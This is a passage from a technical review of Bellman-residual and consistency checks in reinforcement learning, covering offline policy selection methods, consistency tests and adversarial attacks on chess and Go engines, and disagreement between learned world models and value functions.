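| Selector | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
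|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression-based residual | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Mean squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

The better estimate of the residual beat the plain TD error on every game, although the results for individual datasets overlapped on Breakout (73–90% versus 43–77%). Fitted Q-evaluation was slightly ahead on Pong, but the researchers could run it on only one dataset per game. The plain TD error also beat importance sampling on all four games and fitted Q-evaluation on three, which is evidence against the idea that it is useless for choosing policies.

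These results again depended on having good candidates. The shallower of the two network designs had large residuals throughout training, and when it supplied all the candidates, the regression-based method chose policies much worse than the best available. To get smaller residuals, the researchers had to use a deeper network and update the targets less often. These requirements, added to the week or so of computing per Atari dataset mentioned earlier, make a wide search with this method computationally demanding.

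### Held-out errors as a warning sign

Residuals can also help a developer tell when training is going wrong. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examines why agents often get worse when they train more on each new piece of experience. It compares agents that made 1, 3, 9 or 20 training updates per step, measuring TD errors on the training data and on transitions kept out of training.

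To compare these measures, they used each one to choose among the four agents and recorded the chosen agent's actual rank, with 1 as the best. On a simulated fish-swimming task, choosing by held-out TD error gave an average rank of 1.36. Choosing by TD error on training data gave 2.44, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from a random choice. Over seven tasks the difference was much smaller, at 1.61 against 1.70, with a standard error of about 0.05 on each figure.

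On the fish task, held-out TD error was a better guide than even the measured bias of the Q values relative to true returns, which gave an average rank of 2.22. This is plausible because a bias shared by all actions doesn't affect which one the agent takes.

Li and colleagues turned the finding into a training method. Several agents learn from the same experience, each with a different technique for preventing overfitting, and the agent with the lowest held-out TD error chooses the actions. The method often matched or beat the best single technique.

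*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) suggests that changing targets, as well as memorisation of the training data, can raise held-out error. When the algorithm updates the older copy of the network that supplies the targets, the targets for unseen transitions change too, so held-out error can rise even when the network has fitted its previous targets well. In the paper's experiments, larger networks generally had lower TD errors on both training and held-out data.

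For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Steier proposes a more detailed test of whether a type of model, such as a weighted sum of given features, can represent the values at all. The developer collects episodes with a random or varied policy, sets some aside, and fits a separate value function for each step. Working backwards from the last step, the developer trains each function to predict the reward plus the highest value that the next step's function gives. The developer then calculates the mean squared TD error for each step on the episodes set aside.

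Steier reads large errors at every step as a sign that the model cannot represent the true values. Errors that are small at the last steps and grow towards the first suggest that the model can represent the final rewards but not the results of repeated Bellman updates. Errors that are small on the training episodes but large on other episodes point to overfitting.

Noise alone can produce the second pattern. Suppose the last reward depends only on the state, but every earlier step has a random outcome. A perfect set of value functions then has no error at the last step and larger errors before it, so the test would wrongly reject the model. Subtracting an estimate of the noise, as in the helper-function method described earlier, would reduce this problem.

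The test also says nothing about actions missing from the data, so Steier adds a separate check on coverage. It estimates how much weight each logged transition should have under the policy in question and converts the weights into an effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

If 10,000 logged transitions have an effective size of 500, they are about as informative as 500 transitions from the policy itself. Steier suggests an effective size of at least 200 at every step, along with limits on extreme weights, but presents these as practical defaults rather than theoretical thresholds.

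### Letting candidates test each other

The newest selectors go back to signed TD errors and the search, described earlier, for a weighting that exposes a violation. The difficulty is deciding which weightings to try. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, use the candidates themselves. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, scores a candidate Qᵢ by

the largest value, over all candidates Qₖ, of |average of Qₖ × TD error of Qᵢ|

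and chooses the candidate with the lowest score.

In the earlier coin-toss example, the mean squared TD error was lower for the wrong values (1.5 for H and 0.5 for T) than for the true values (2 and 0). In the tournament, the true values score 0 because their TD errors average zero in every state. The wrong values score 0.25, which comes from using the true values as weights.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on value functions estimated by simulation rather than on trained value networks. They made 15 versions of the Hopper robot with different gravity and 15 with different amounts of random noise. One version served as the real environment. For each version, they estimated the values of a fixed policy by averaging 128 simulated runs, so one candidate in each set was correct apart from sampling error. Given 3,200 transitions from the real version, the selectors had to pick the value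 function that best predicted the policy's return.

LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout. Other methods sometimes beat it but failed badly when a different version became the real one. BVFT, the older tournament that groups states by rounded values, mostly selected the same candidates as the mean squared TD error, perhaps because 3,200 transitions are too few to fill its groups. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed by a moderate amount. Very similar candidates predict almost the same return, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference, and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

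A smaller experiment had five candidates and let some selectors use the candidates' underlying simulators. Liu and colleagues used this access to build a version of the regression-based method whose options always included the correct one-step prediction. LSTD-Tournament was generally more accurate, although they had expected the extra information to help.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain which weighting would be ideal. If the checker could weight each TD error by the candidate's own value error, the average would be

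average of error(s, a) × [error(s, a) − γ × expected next error]

When the log comes from the audited policy's long-run behaviour, this is at least 1 − γ times the mean squared value error, so it is zero only if the values in the log are right. In the coin-toss example, both equal 0.125.

The checker doesn't know the value error, but if one candidate is correct, subtracting it from another gives the other's exact error. The method therefore weights each candidate's TD errors by its difference from every other candidate and records the worst result. It also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. Without the penalty, comparison with a very bad candidate could produce enormous weights and give a high error score to a good candidate that is only slightly wrong.

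When the log comes from a policy other than the one being evaluated, the weighted average can be close to zero even if the errors are large. A second version of the method is meant to prevent this by also weighting each transition by an estimated ratio of the evaluated policy's occupancy to the log's.

The table shows the average error in the predicted return after selection with 3,200 transitions. The first three columns give errors in units of return on Liu and colleagues' Hopper data. DeepOPE is a benchmark with four simulated robots, and the candidates here were 60 networks trained by fitted Q-evaluation. The DeepOPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns.

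| Selector | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, five candidates | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |
| LSTD-Tournament, as in the formula above | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, rescaled version | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Differences as weights | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Differences and estimated occupancy | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |

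The mean squared TD error came last in every column. In the main Hopper tests, its choices had almost four times the error of the best method's choices. Poor coverage roughly tripled the best method's error, so a better selector could not make up for missing data.

The occupancy correction helped when van der Laan and colleagues included some relevant data in the log. In one experiment, about a tenth of the recorded Hopper episodes came from the audited policy, and the corrected version had lower average error than the uncorrected version and both forms of LSTD-Tournament at every sample size shown.

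On DeepOPE, even the best selector had an average error of 0.587. Someone who knew the best and worst returns could do better by always guessing the midpoint, which is never off by more than 0.5 on this scale. The four tournament methods barely differed from one another.

### Why the results differ

Zitovsky and colleagues' better estimator doesn't resolve Fujimoto and colleagues' main objection. It removes noise from the targets, but the robot experiments had no such noise. If a network has a TD error of zero on every logged transition, its mean squared TD error is zero, an accurate regression reproduces its values, and every weighted average of its TD errors is zero. None of these selectors can rank the true value function above that network, however wrong the network's values are.

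The candidates in the successful experiments were unlikely to have this problem, because nobody had trained them to make their own residuals small. The Atari networks learned from fixed targets, and Liu and colleagues' value functions came from simulators. I would expect a network trained directly to minimize its residual to do well in any of these selections, whether or not its values were accurate.

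 The tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid point that way.

Noise accounts for another part of the disagreement. The plain TD error worked well for the bicycle, which had little randomness, and badly for the health app and the noisy versions of Hopper. Its good results on Atari also fit the difference in goals, since those tests scored how well the policies played, not how accurately their values were estimated.

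The evidence on fitted Q-evaluation is harder to reconcile. It was the more accurate method on all of Fujimoto and colleagues' noisy logs, but as a selector it did worse than even the plain TD error on three Atari games. Its sensitivity to settings may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also report that its training often diverged in preliminary work with one family of policies. Someone still has to choose its settings, which is the problem the residual-based selectors are meant to solve.

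It is also unclear whether the regression-based method or the tournaments work better at scale. The tournaments performed best on Hopper, but with only a handful of candidates. The Atari results are for the regression-based method, which van der Laan and colleagues' main comparison leaves out. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that no selection method working from a log can, in general, match someone who knows in advance which class of models is best.

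A developer may not need to identify a single best policy, because there may be resources to try several in the real system. For this reason, Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask selection methods for a full ranking. The developer can then use residuals to choose a shortlist and rank the shortlisted policies by their observed returns, which do not depend on the values assigned to missing actions.

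## Can consistency checks expose mistakes in game engines?

Chess and Go suit Bellman checks unusually well. The rules are public, moves have no random outcomes and the only reward is the final result, so a checker can calculate the residual at any position exactly. But the best engines play far better than any person, so people can't reliably judge whether the engines' evaluations are correct.

Many engines score a position for the player about to move, from 1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss, with 0 for a draw. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the Bellman equation for best play is

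V(s) = max over moves of [−V(s′)]

where s′ is the position the opponent then faces. There is no discounting, so the best move should leave the evaluation unchanged apart from the switch of sides.

### Four checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Two of their four checks come from the Bellman equation:

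- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- Recommended move: if the engine plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should stay about the same.

The other two are symmetry checks, which compare two versions of one position and don't involve a next state. The first swaps White's and Black's pieces. The second rotates or reflects the board, which doesn't change the position's value if there are no pawns or castling rights.

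For the first three checks, the researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the last check they generated 200,000 artificial ones. Leela searched 400 nodes, or positions, for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often the evaluation shifted by more than a given amount on the scale from −1 to 1.

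| Check | Type | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | Bellman | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Bellman | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping sides | Symmetry | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rotating or reflecting | Symmetry | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a shift of 0.5 means that the estimated chance of winning changes by 25 percentage points. Shifts of this size followed about 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves. The smallest shifts are weaker evidence of a mistake. Uncertainty about the result falls as the game goes on, so Fluri and colleagues accept changes of around 1/N when N half-moves remain, or about 0.05 with 20 half-moves left.

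### What a failed check proves

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Leela defines the value of a position as the value of its best move, so the 68% and the 0% were both estimates of the rook move's value, and at least one must be wrong. If we read the 68% as an estimate of the position's value instead, the two numbers need not conflict, since Black may have had a better move that really was worth 68%. This ambiguity disappears when the move is forced, because Black then has no better move.

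The true value of a position is its value under best play, so no move can improve the position of the player who makes it. If the engine's evaluation for that player rises after a move, even a random one, at least one of the two evaluations is wrong. A fall may just mean that the move was bad.

### More search and better-aimed tests

A tree search passes evaluations back from later positions to earlier ones, much as repeated Bellman updates do. It should therefore remove many contradictions before the checker sees them, and Fluri and colleagues' results for recommended moves bear this out:

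| Search nodes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first row shows the results for the learned value function itself, without search. Shifts of more than 0.25 were over 50 times as common there as with 400 nodes. Increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

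Random sampling has to test more positions to find rarer failures, so Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm on the rotation check. It starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those whose evaluation changes most when the board turns by 180°, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, random sampling found shifts of more than 0.75 in 0.01% of positions. The genetic algorithm found them in 0.09%, but it found fewer shifts of more than 0.05. An auditor could use the same kind of search for the recommended-move check.

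Failure rates are a poor guide to which engine is stronger. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, another superhuman engine, in a version with a neural network and an older version with evaluation rules written by experts. When both searched 81,000 nodes, the network version would win a large majority of games between them. But recommended moves shifted the evaluation by more than 0.25 about equally often, in 5.1% of positions for the network version and 4.4% for the older one. (These rates aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily.)

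### Do the failures matter?

In 2023 Manuel Méndez and colleagues reported many inconsistencies in Stockfish. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced the results but questioned their importance. The original tests looked only ten half-moves ahead, and many of the positions were random or artificial. With positions from real games and a depth of 20, the failure rate for the recommended-move check fell by about 7 percentage points on average. Both changes were needed, since greater depth alone made failures on the original positions more common.

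Martin and colleagues traced most of the symmetry failures at depth 10 to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. To save time, Stockfish skips lines that can't affect its choice given what it has already found. Rotating the board changes the order, and therefore which lines it skips. When they made it use the same order for the original and rotated positions, more than 95% of the differences disappeared in random positions and about two-thirds in positions from real games. At depth 20, the same change fully removed only about 10% of the differences in random positions and 5% in positions from real games. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, with up to 15 minutes of search for each, every failure disappeared beyond some depth.

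They conclude that the behaviour is "a feature, not a bug", since making the order consistent would slow the engine down without making it play better. That is a reasonable view for Stockfish's developers, but two different values for equivalent positions can't both be correct, and in the Leela example the error led to a losing move. An auditor should test an engine on the positions and with the amount of search it will have in practice, because failures at depth 10 are weak evidence about an engine that people run at depth 30.

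Language models do far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked each of six models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 chess positions without pawns and the same positions rotated by 180°. Even the most consistent model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared legal rotated positions illegal. On four other tests, the more consistent models were generally also more accurate, with only the top two changing places. The audit mainly tested symmetry. It also included pairs of positions one move apart, but the researchers chose the moves at random, so even correct evaluations could differ.

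### Wrong answers that pass

Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors, and that even when better models pass simple checks, they should not be trusted absolutely. An extreme example is an engine that scores every unfinished game as a draw. It passes both symmetry checks, and it passes both Bellman checks until a move ends the game.

Researchers can look for such errors directly in small or solved games. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero, the self-play method on which Leela is based, to play noughts and crosses, then compared its evaluations with the true value of every legal position. The paper reports that the program quickly learned to play very well, but its values were least accurate in positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

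*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) made a similar comparison for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a grid, and the player left with the poisoned corner loses. Standard AlphaZero remained far from perfect play in both games. With an extra training signal, it played perfectly in full games of Chomp on a 10 × 11 board, but not on a 9 × 10 board or in Connect Four.

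Ordinary games rarely reach the positions where such errors lie. An opponent who knows about them can steer the game there.

### The Go engine that didn't see the trap

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine at the time. Their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Amateurs nevertheless beat the attacking program.

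The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounding and capturing the loop. KataGo's network badly misjudges whether such groups are safe, although even a beginner could often see the danger. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

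KataGo's estimate was wrong for most of the game as a forecast of the result against this opponent, since KataGo nearly always lost, but it could have been right until much later as an estimate of the value under best play. In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, the estimate passed 90% before move 10, and KataGo could still have saved the group and won easily until move 189.

They also measured how many moves before the capture KataGo had its last chance to win. The average was 6.4 moves in games where KataGo searched 1,600 positions per move, and 8.4 in games where it searched 10 million. If the estimate collapses one move before the capture, KataGo still predicts a win for roughly five to seven moves after the game is lost. The gap can be much longer. When a Go expert on the team used the same trick against a KataGo-based bot, the bot resigned 48 moves after its group had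 become impossible to save.

### When would a check have shown the error?

Comparing KataGo's estimates from one move to the next would have revealed almost no inconsistency until the collapse, because successive estimates above 99% have residuals close to zero whether or not the estimates are right. The drop of nearly 100 percentage points would have been obvious, but by then the game was lost.

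A collapse in the engine's value estimate proves an error if it comes right after the opponent's move. A best-play value already assumes the opponent's best reply, so no reply, however strange, can lower it. In some games the warning is less abrupt. In one, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss.

Whole-game results reveal the problem more easily. If estimates of 99% were accurate forecasts against this opponent, KataGo would lose two such games in a row only once in 10,000 pairs. But someone first has to find the opponent, and Wang and colleagues used about 14% as much computing power to train theirs as KataGo's developers used to train KataGo.

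A deeper search can sometimes find the error earlier, because it compares the current estimate with positions many moves ahead. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had one last chance to win but chose a losing move after searching 1,600 positions. They then gave it more search:

| Positions searched | Winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
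| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Stronger versions of the attack create traps that are harder to detect. In five positions from games it had lost while searching a million positions per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

A one-step check would have exposed the mistake behind an earlier attack by the same team. The attack tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing when the opponent could also pass and end the game with more points. In 250 games, KataGo's network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. The rules alone determine the result if the opponent passes, so a checker who looked at every possible reply would have found one that ended the game in a loss. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 15% when KataGo searched only eight positions per move, and the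 attack stopped working at 32. The loop attack is harder to detect because the result is several moves away and there are many possible continuations to check.

A different kind of consistency check could have exposed the misjudged loops before the capture. Wang and colleagues took positions with a loop and broke it by changing the colour of one or two stones. This didn't affect the safety of any group or the best next move, and it changed the score by at most a point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. But the researchers already knew that loops were the problem, and they needed an expert to confirm that the altered stones didn't matter.

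### Repairing the errors

Once a check has found a mistake, the obvious remedy is to train on it. KataGo's developer began to include loop positions in training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new attacker |
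|---|---|---|
| Training on loop positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All three attackers used new variants of the loop trick. To a human player, the variants differ only slightly and are no harder to defend against. The defended programs had learned to handle the examples in their training but not the trick in general. An auditor who reports a list of failures should therefore expect the developer to fix those particular failures, and should test the repaired engine on new cases.

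### Training for equal values along the best line

Consistency can also be part of training. *Efficient Learning for AlphaZero via Path Consistency* (Zhao, Tu and Xu, 2022) uses the condition that all positions along the best line of play should have the same value when scored from one player's point of view. This applies the recommended-move check to a whole sequence of moves. Their program, PCZero, is a version of AlphaZero whose training favours values that meet the condition, both along the moves of past games and along lines the search has explored.

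The method improved play in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of the board. On a 13 × 13 board, PCZero won 94.1% of its games against the program that won the 2015 Computer Olympiad, compared with 84.3% for AlphaZero. Zhao and colleagues used only 900,000 games of self-play. They also report improvements in Othello and Gomoku. *Generalized Weighted Path Consistency for Mastering Atari Games* (2023) extends the idea to tasks with rewards along the way, and weights the explored lines differently because some of their values are less certain than others.

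These results suggest that contradictions between neighbouring values can help reveal errors. However, passing the check is weaker evidence of accuracy for a program trained to pass it, as with the robot value functions trained directly on their residuals. The condition also holds when every value is wrong by the same amount. KataGo's estimates were almost equal for most of each lost game, so a penalty for unequal values would have corrected little before the collapse. To learn that the earlier estimates were wrong, the program would have needed training games in which an opponent captured the loop, and such loops rarely arise in self-play.

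## Can a learned model and its value function check each other?

A chess engine knows exactly which position follows each move. A robot, or a program that plays video games from the screen, usually has no such rules to consult, so many systems learn a world model from experience and search that instead. The planner imagines several sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards along each one, and uses a value function V to estimate everything that comes after the last imagined step. A plan of k steps gets the score

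r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(ŝₖ)

where the hats mark the model's predictions. When k is small, almost all of any error in the final value carries over to the score.

In some of these systems, such as DeepMind's MuZero, one network turns the screen into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and the model predicts the next list. Training favors lists that lead to the right rewards, values and actions, whether or not they match the list for the real next screen. A person therefore can't look at a predicted state and judge whether it is realistic.

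### Comparing direct and imagined values

A system like this has several ways to estimate the value of a state. It can use V directly, or imagine one or more steps first:

V₀(s) = V(s)

V₁(s) = expected [r̂₀ + γV(ŝ₁)]

V₂(s) = expected [r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²V(ŝ₂)]

and so on, with actions chosen by the policy under evaluation. If the model and V are both right, all these numbers are equal. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use their standard deviation as a warning that the system is in unfamiliar territory. A checker can calculate it in any state, real or imagined, without collecting new data.

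This is a Bellman test with the model in place of the environment. The difference V₀ − V₁ is the residual at s according to the model, and each later difference is the same residual one step further ahead, with more discounting. If T̂ is the Bellman operator calculated with the model, then

V − T̂V = (V − TV) + (TV − T̂V)

The first bracket is the real residual of V, and the second is the error the model introduces when it recomputes the values. If the left side is nonzero, at least one of the brackets is too, but a left side of zero may only mean that the two errors cancel.

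Suppose V again gives 2 for A and 1 for B in the opening example, where γ = 0.9 and the true values are 0.9 and 1. With a correct model, V₀, V₁ and V₂ at A are 2, 0.9 and 0.9, so their standard deviation is 0.52. But if the model has wrongly learned a reward of 1.1 for the step from A to B, all three estimates are 2 and their standard deviation is zero, although V's value for A is still 1.1 too high.

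The model and V could plausibly share mistakes of this kind, because they usually learn from the same data and often share the network that encodes observations. In Dreamer, which learns from images, V learns only from episodes that the model generates. Training therefore pushes V to agree with the model, even where the model is wrong.

### Does the spread flag unfamiliar situations?

The simplest test by Filos and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid with no rewards, in which an agent moved at random for 500 steps. They removed every transition into or out of one corner from the training data, and the spread was higher there than in the cells the agent had visited. Because all rewards were zero, the disagreement in the corner came from the random numbers used to initialize the model and the values, which no data had corrected. If both had started at zero, they would have agreed about the corner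 even if it had contained a reward.

A larger test used five video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained for 100 million frames each, on different numbers of levels, and then played both familiar and new levels. The spread was always low on familiar levels and higher on new ones. With more training levels, the spread on new levels fell and the agents played them better.

Filos and colleagues added fixed random networks to these agents' reward and value predictions to make the estimates differ more in unvisited states. A system without that addition may give weaker warnings. The formula for this test covers only V₁ to V₅, so an auditor who wants to test the direct value has to include it. In the example with the correct model, V₁ and V₂ are both 0.9, so the spread between them is zero even though the direct value is 2.

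Other experiments used the spread to guide behaviour. In one, a simulated walker received no reward for a step unless its performance passed a threshold, which made good behaviour hard to discover. At the highest threshold, Dreamer scored 80 out of a possible 1,000. Planning with the average of the estimates scored 210, and adding a bonus for disagreement raised that to 330. An ensemble of separately trained value functions scored 280. With only three runs per method and standard errors of 50 to 70, the gap between 280 and 330 is weak evidence that the bonus works better than the ensemble.

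Averaging also helped on MinAtar. In Breakout, an agent that used the average scored 22.0, compared with 13.8 for one that used only V₁ and 4.2 for one that used only V₅. This suggests the estimates' errors were at least partly independent.

These results show that disagreement can point to unfamiliar states, but not that it tracks the size of the value error, and related signals can fail badly. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, measured disagreement among five predictors of the next state in Dreamer-style models on four control tasks. When an imagined episode began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the real error kept growing. The imagined episodes had drifted towards situations common in training, and the predicted rewards were too high on average. The same drift could hide errors from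 a test based on V, since the model and V are most likely to agree in familiar situations.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, opened a door in a maze that had been sealed during training. On DreamerV3, one version of Dreamer, nine of the ten existing uncertainty measures they tried tended to rate the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze, and the tenth was close to chance. They didn't test the disagreement between V₀, V₁ and later estimates, so its performance on this test is unknown.

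A signal can also detect unfamiliar situations correctly but predict danger poorly. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) added a penalty for disagreement among world models to a simulated robot's planner. Collisions rose from 26% to 34% of episodes, apparently because the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places that were not necessarily safe. Replacing the penalty with a predictor trained on past collisions cut the rate to 14%, and using the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut it to 1%. Wang recommends measuring how well any internal signal predicts real outcomes before relying on it. Wang tested only one environment, where the robot sees only part of its surroundings, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better when everything is visible and the dynamics are smooth.

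### Training the model and values to agree

If accurate models and values agree, it is tempting to make agreement a training goal. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, did this by generating imagined episodes and reducing the squared TD errors along them. They compared three versions:

- The residual version can change everything in the TD error: the value of the current state, the predicted reward and the value of the next state.
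- The direct version holds the predicted reward and next value fixed and changes the current value. After the first imagined step, the current state is itself a prediction, so this version also changes the model's transitions.
- The reverse version holds the current value fixed and changes the predicted reward and the next value.

All three versions also kept the usual training on real data. In small random tasks, the direct version learned the values of a fixed policy faster than a method that adjusted only the values to fit the model. The residual version didn't help, and the reverse version made the results worse. With neural networks, the direct version beat the baseline on all but one of six tasks (five Atari games and the puzzle game Sokoban), while the residual version did badly. Across all 57 games in the Atari benchmark, the direct version gave a modest improvement.

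Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the residual version learned trivial solutions, such as predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere. These predictions agree perfectly for any number of imagined steps, but if the real reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the predicted value is too low by 100. Farquhar and colleagues therefore state that "self-consistency is not all you need", and that some training on real data must anchor the predictions.

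Even with that anchor, errors can spread. When the researchers added random errors to the initial reward model, the direct version's benefit shrank faster than that of the method that changed only the values. A wrong reward can distort the model's transitions, which then distort the values further. The researchers also warn that some bad starting values could reinforce themselves.

The main drawback for an auditor is that disagreement between the model and V becomes a less informative warning. The most effective variant started its imagined episodes from slightly altered latent states and chose half of its actions at random. This trained the model and V to agree in situations beyond the recorded data, where a checker would most need them to disagree if they were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues measured learning speed and game scores, so their experiments don't show how informative disagreement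 remains. The robot value functions that Fujimoto and colleagues trained directly on their residuals give reason for pessimism. New transitions from the real environment are still a fair test, because training the model and V to agree can't change what the environment does.

### From imagined returns to real ones

A developer may also want to know how far a policy's real return will be from the return it earns inside the model. There is an exact answer. Let V̂ be the policy's true value function inside the model, so that V̂ satisfies the model's Bellman equation perfectly:

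V̂(s) = expected [r̂ + γV̂(ŝ′)]

Now audit V̂ against the real environment. For each state and action, define the model residual as

b(s, a) = [r + γ × expected V̂(s′)] − [r̂ + γ × expected V̂(ŝ′)]

The first bracket uses the real reward and next state, and the second uses the model's predictions. Averaged over the policy's actions, the second bracket is V̂(s), so b is the ordinary Bellman residual of V̂ with the sign reversed. We already know that a value error equals the average residual over the policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. Reversing the sign on both sides gives the simulation identity:

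real return − imagined return = 1/(1 − γ) × average b over the policy's real occupancy

If the model overstates every reward by 0.01 and is otherwise correct, b is −0.01 everywhere. With γ = 0.99, the real return is 1 lower than the imagined one. Errors in predicting the next state matter only if they change its value. If the model gets only the colour of the sky wrong, b is zero as long as the colour doesn't affect future rewards.

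The average is over the states the policy visits in reality, so a checker can't calculate it from imagined episodes alone. The internal test can't replace this average either, because if V equals V̂ exactly, then V₀, V₁ and all later estimates agree, however large b is.

### When errors cancel in a ranking

To choose between two policies, a developer needs only the difference between their returns. Ariq and Ahmad subtract one simulation identity from the other:

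error in the gap = 1/(1 − γ) × (average b for the first policy − average b for the second)

Each average uses the residual and occupancy of its own policy. If the model overstates every reward by 0.01, both imagined returns are 1 too high, but the gap between them is still correct. The gap is correct whenever both returns are off by the same amount, however large.

Errors cancel only partially when they depend on the state. Suppose the model overstates rewards by 0.1 on ice and is right everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, it overestimates the value of a policy with 50% of its occupancy on ice by 5, and that of a policy with 10% on ice by 1. Its estimate of the gap between them is therefore off by 4 in favour of the first policy. In general, a ranking is most reliable when the policies have similar residuals and visit similar states.

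A developer who searches over all possible policies can't count on an imperfect model to rank them correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers models with correct rewards but imperfect transitions. If policies can mix actions in any way, such a model must either reproduce the real ranking exactly, rate all policies equally, or put at least one pair of policies in the wrong order.

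Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how accurate a model must be to rule out large ones. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and a large reversal is a pair of policies whose real gap exceeds 1 in one direction while the imagined gap exceeds 1 in the other. Guaranteeing that no such pair exists requires the model's probability for every set of next states to be within about 0.0001 of the real one. With γ = 0.9, the tolerance is about 0.012. These limits are exact for the worst case, but a model with larger errors may still rank a short list of policies correctly.

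### What a few real episodes can confirm

Ariq and Ahmad tested such rankings on two simulated robot tasks, cheetah-run and walker-walk. For each task they collected 45 policies, from three training algorithms with three random seeds each, at five stages of training. They fitted a world model to 500,000 transitions, then ran every policy for 128 imagined episodes and 50 real ones, each 500 steps long.

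The model ranked the policies well. Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.962 for cheetah-run and 0.800 for walker-walk. About 19 and 99 of the 990 pairs, respectively, were reversed. The walker-walk ranking was good even though the highest imagined return was only 136.5, while the highest real return was 171.0.

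The errors partly cancelled. For policies from the same training run, the error in the gap was 67% of the sum of the two policies' separate errors on cheetah-run, and 11% on walker-walk. But errors didn't always cancel most for closely related policies, since on cheetah-run the figure was lower, at 61%, for policies from different seeds.

A model can rank policies well overall and still rank a poor one first. On walker-walk, the average loss from choosing the policy with the highest imagined return rose by about three-quarters when the number of candidates increased from 8 to 32. With more candidates, the model is more likely to overrate one enough to rank it first.

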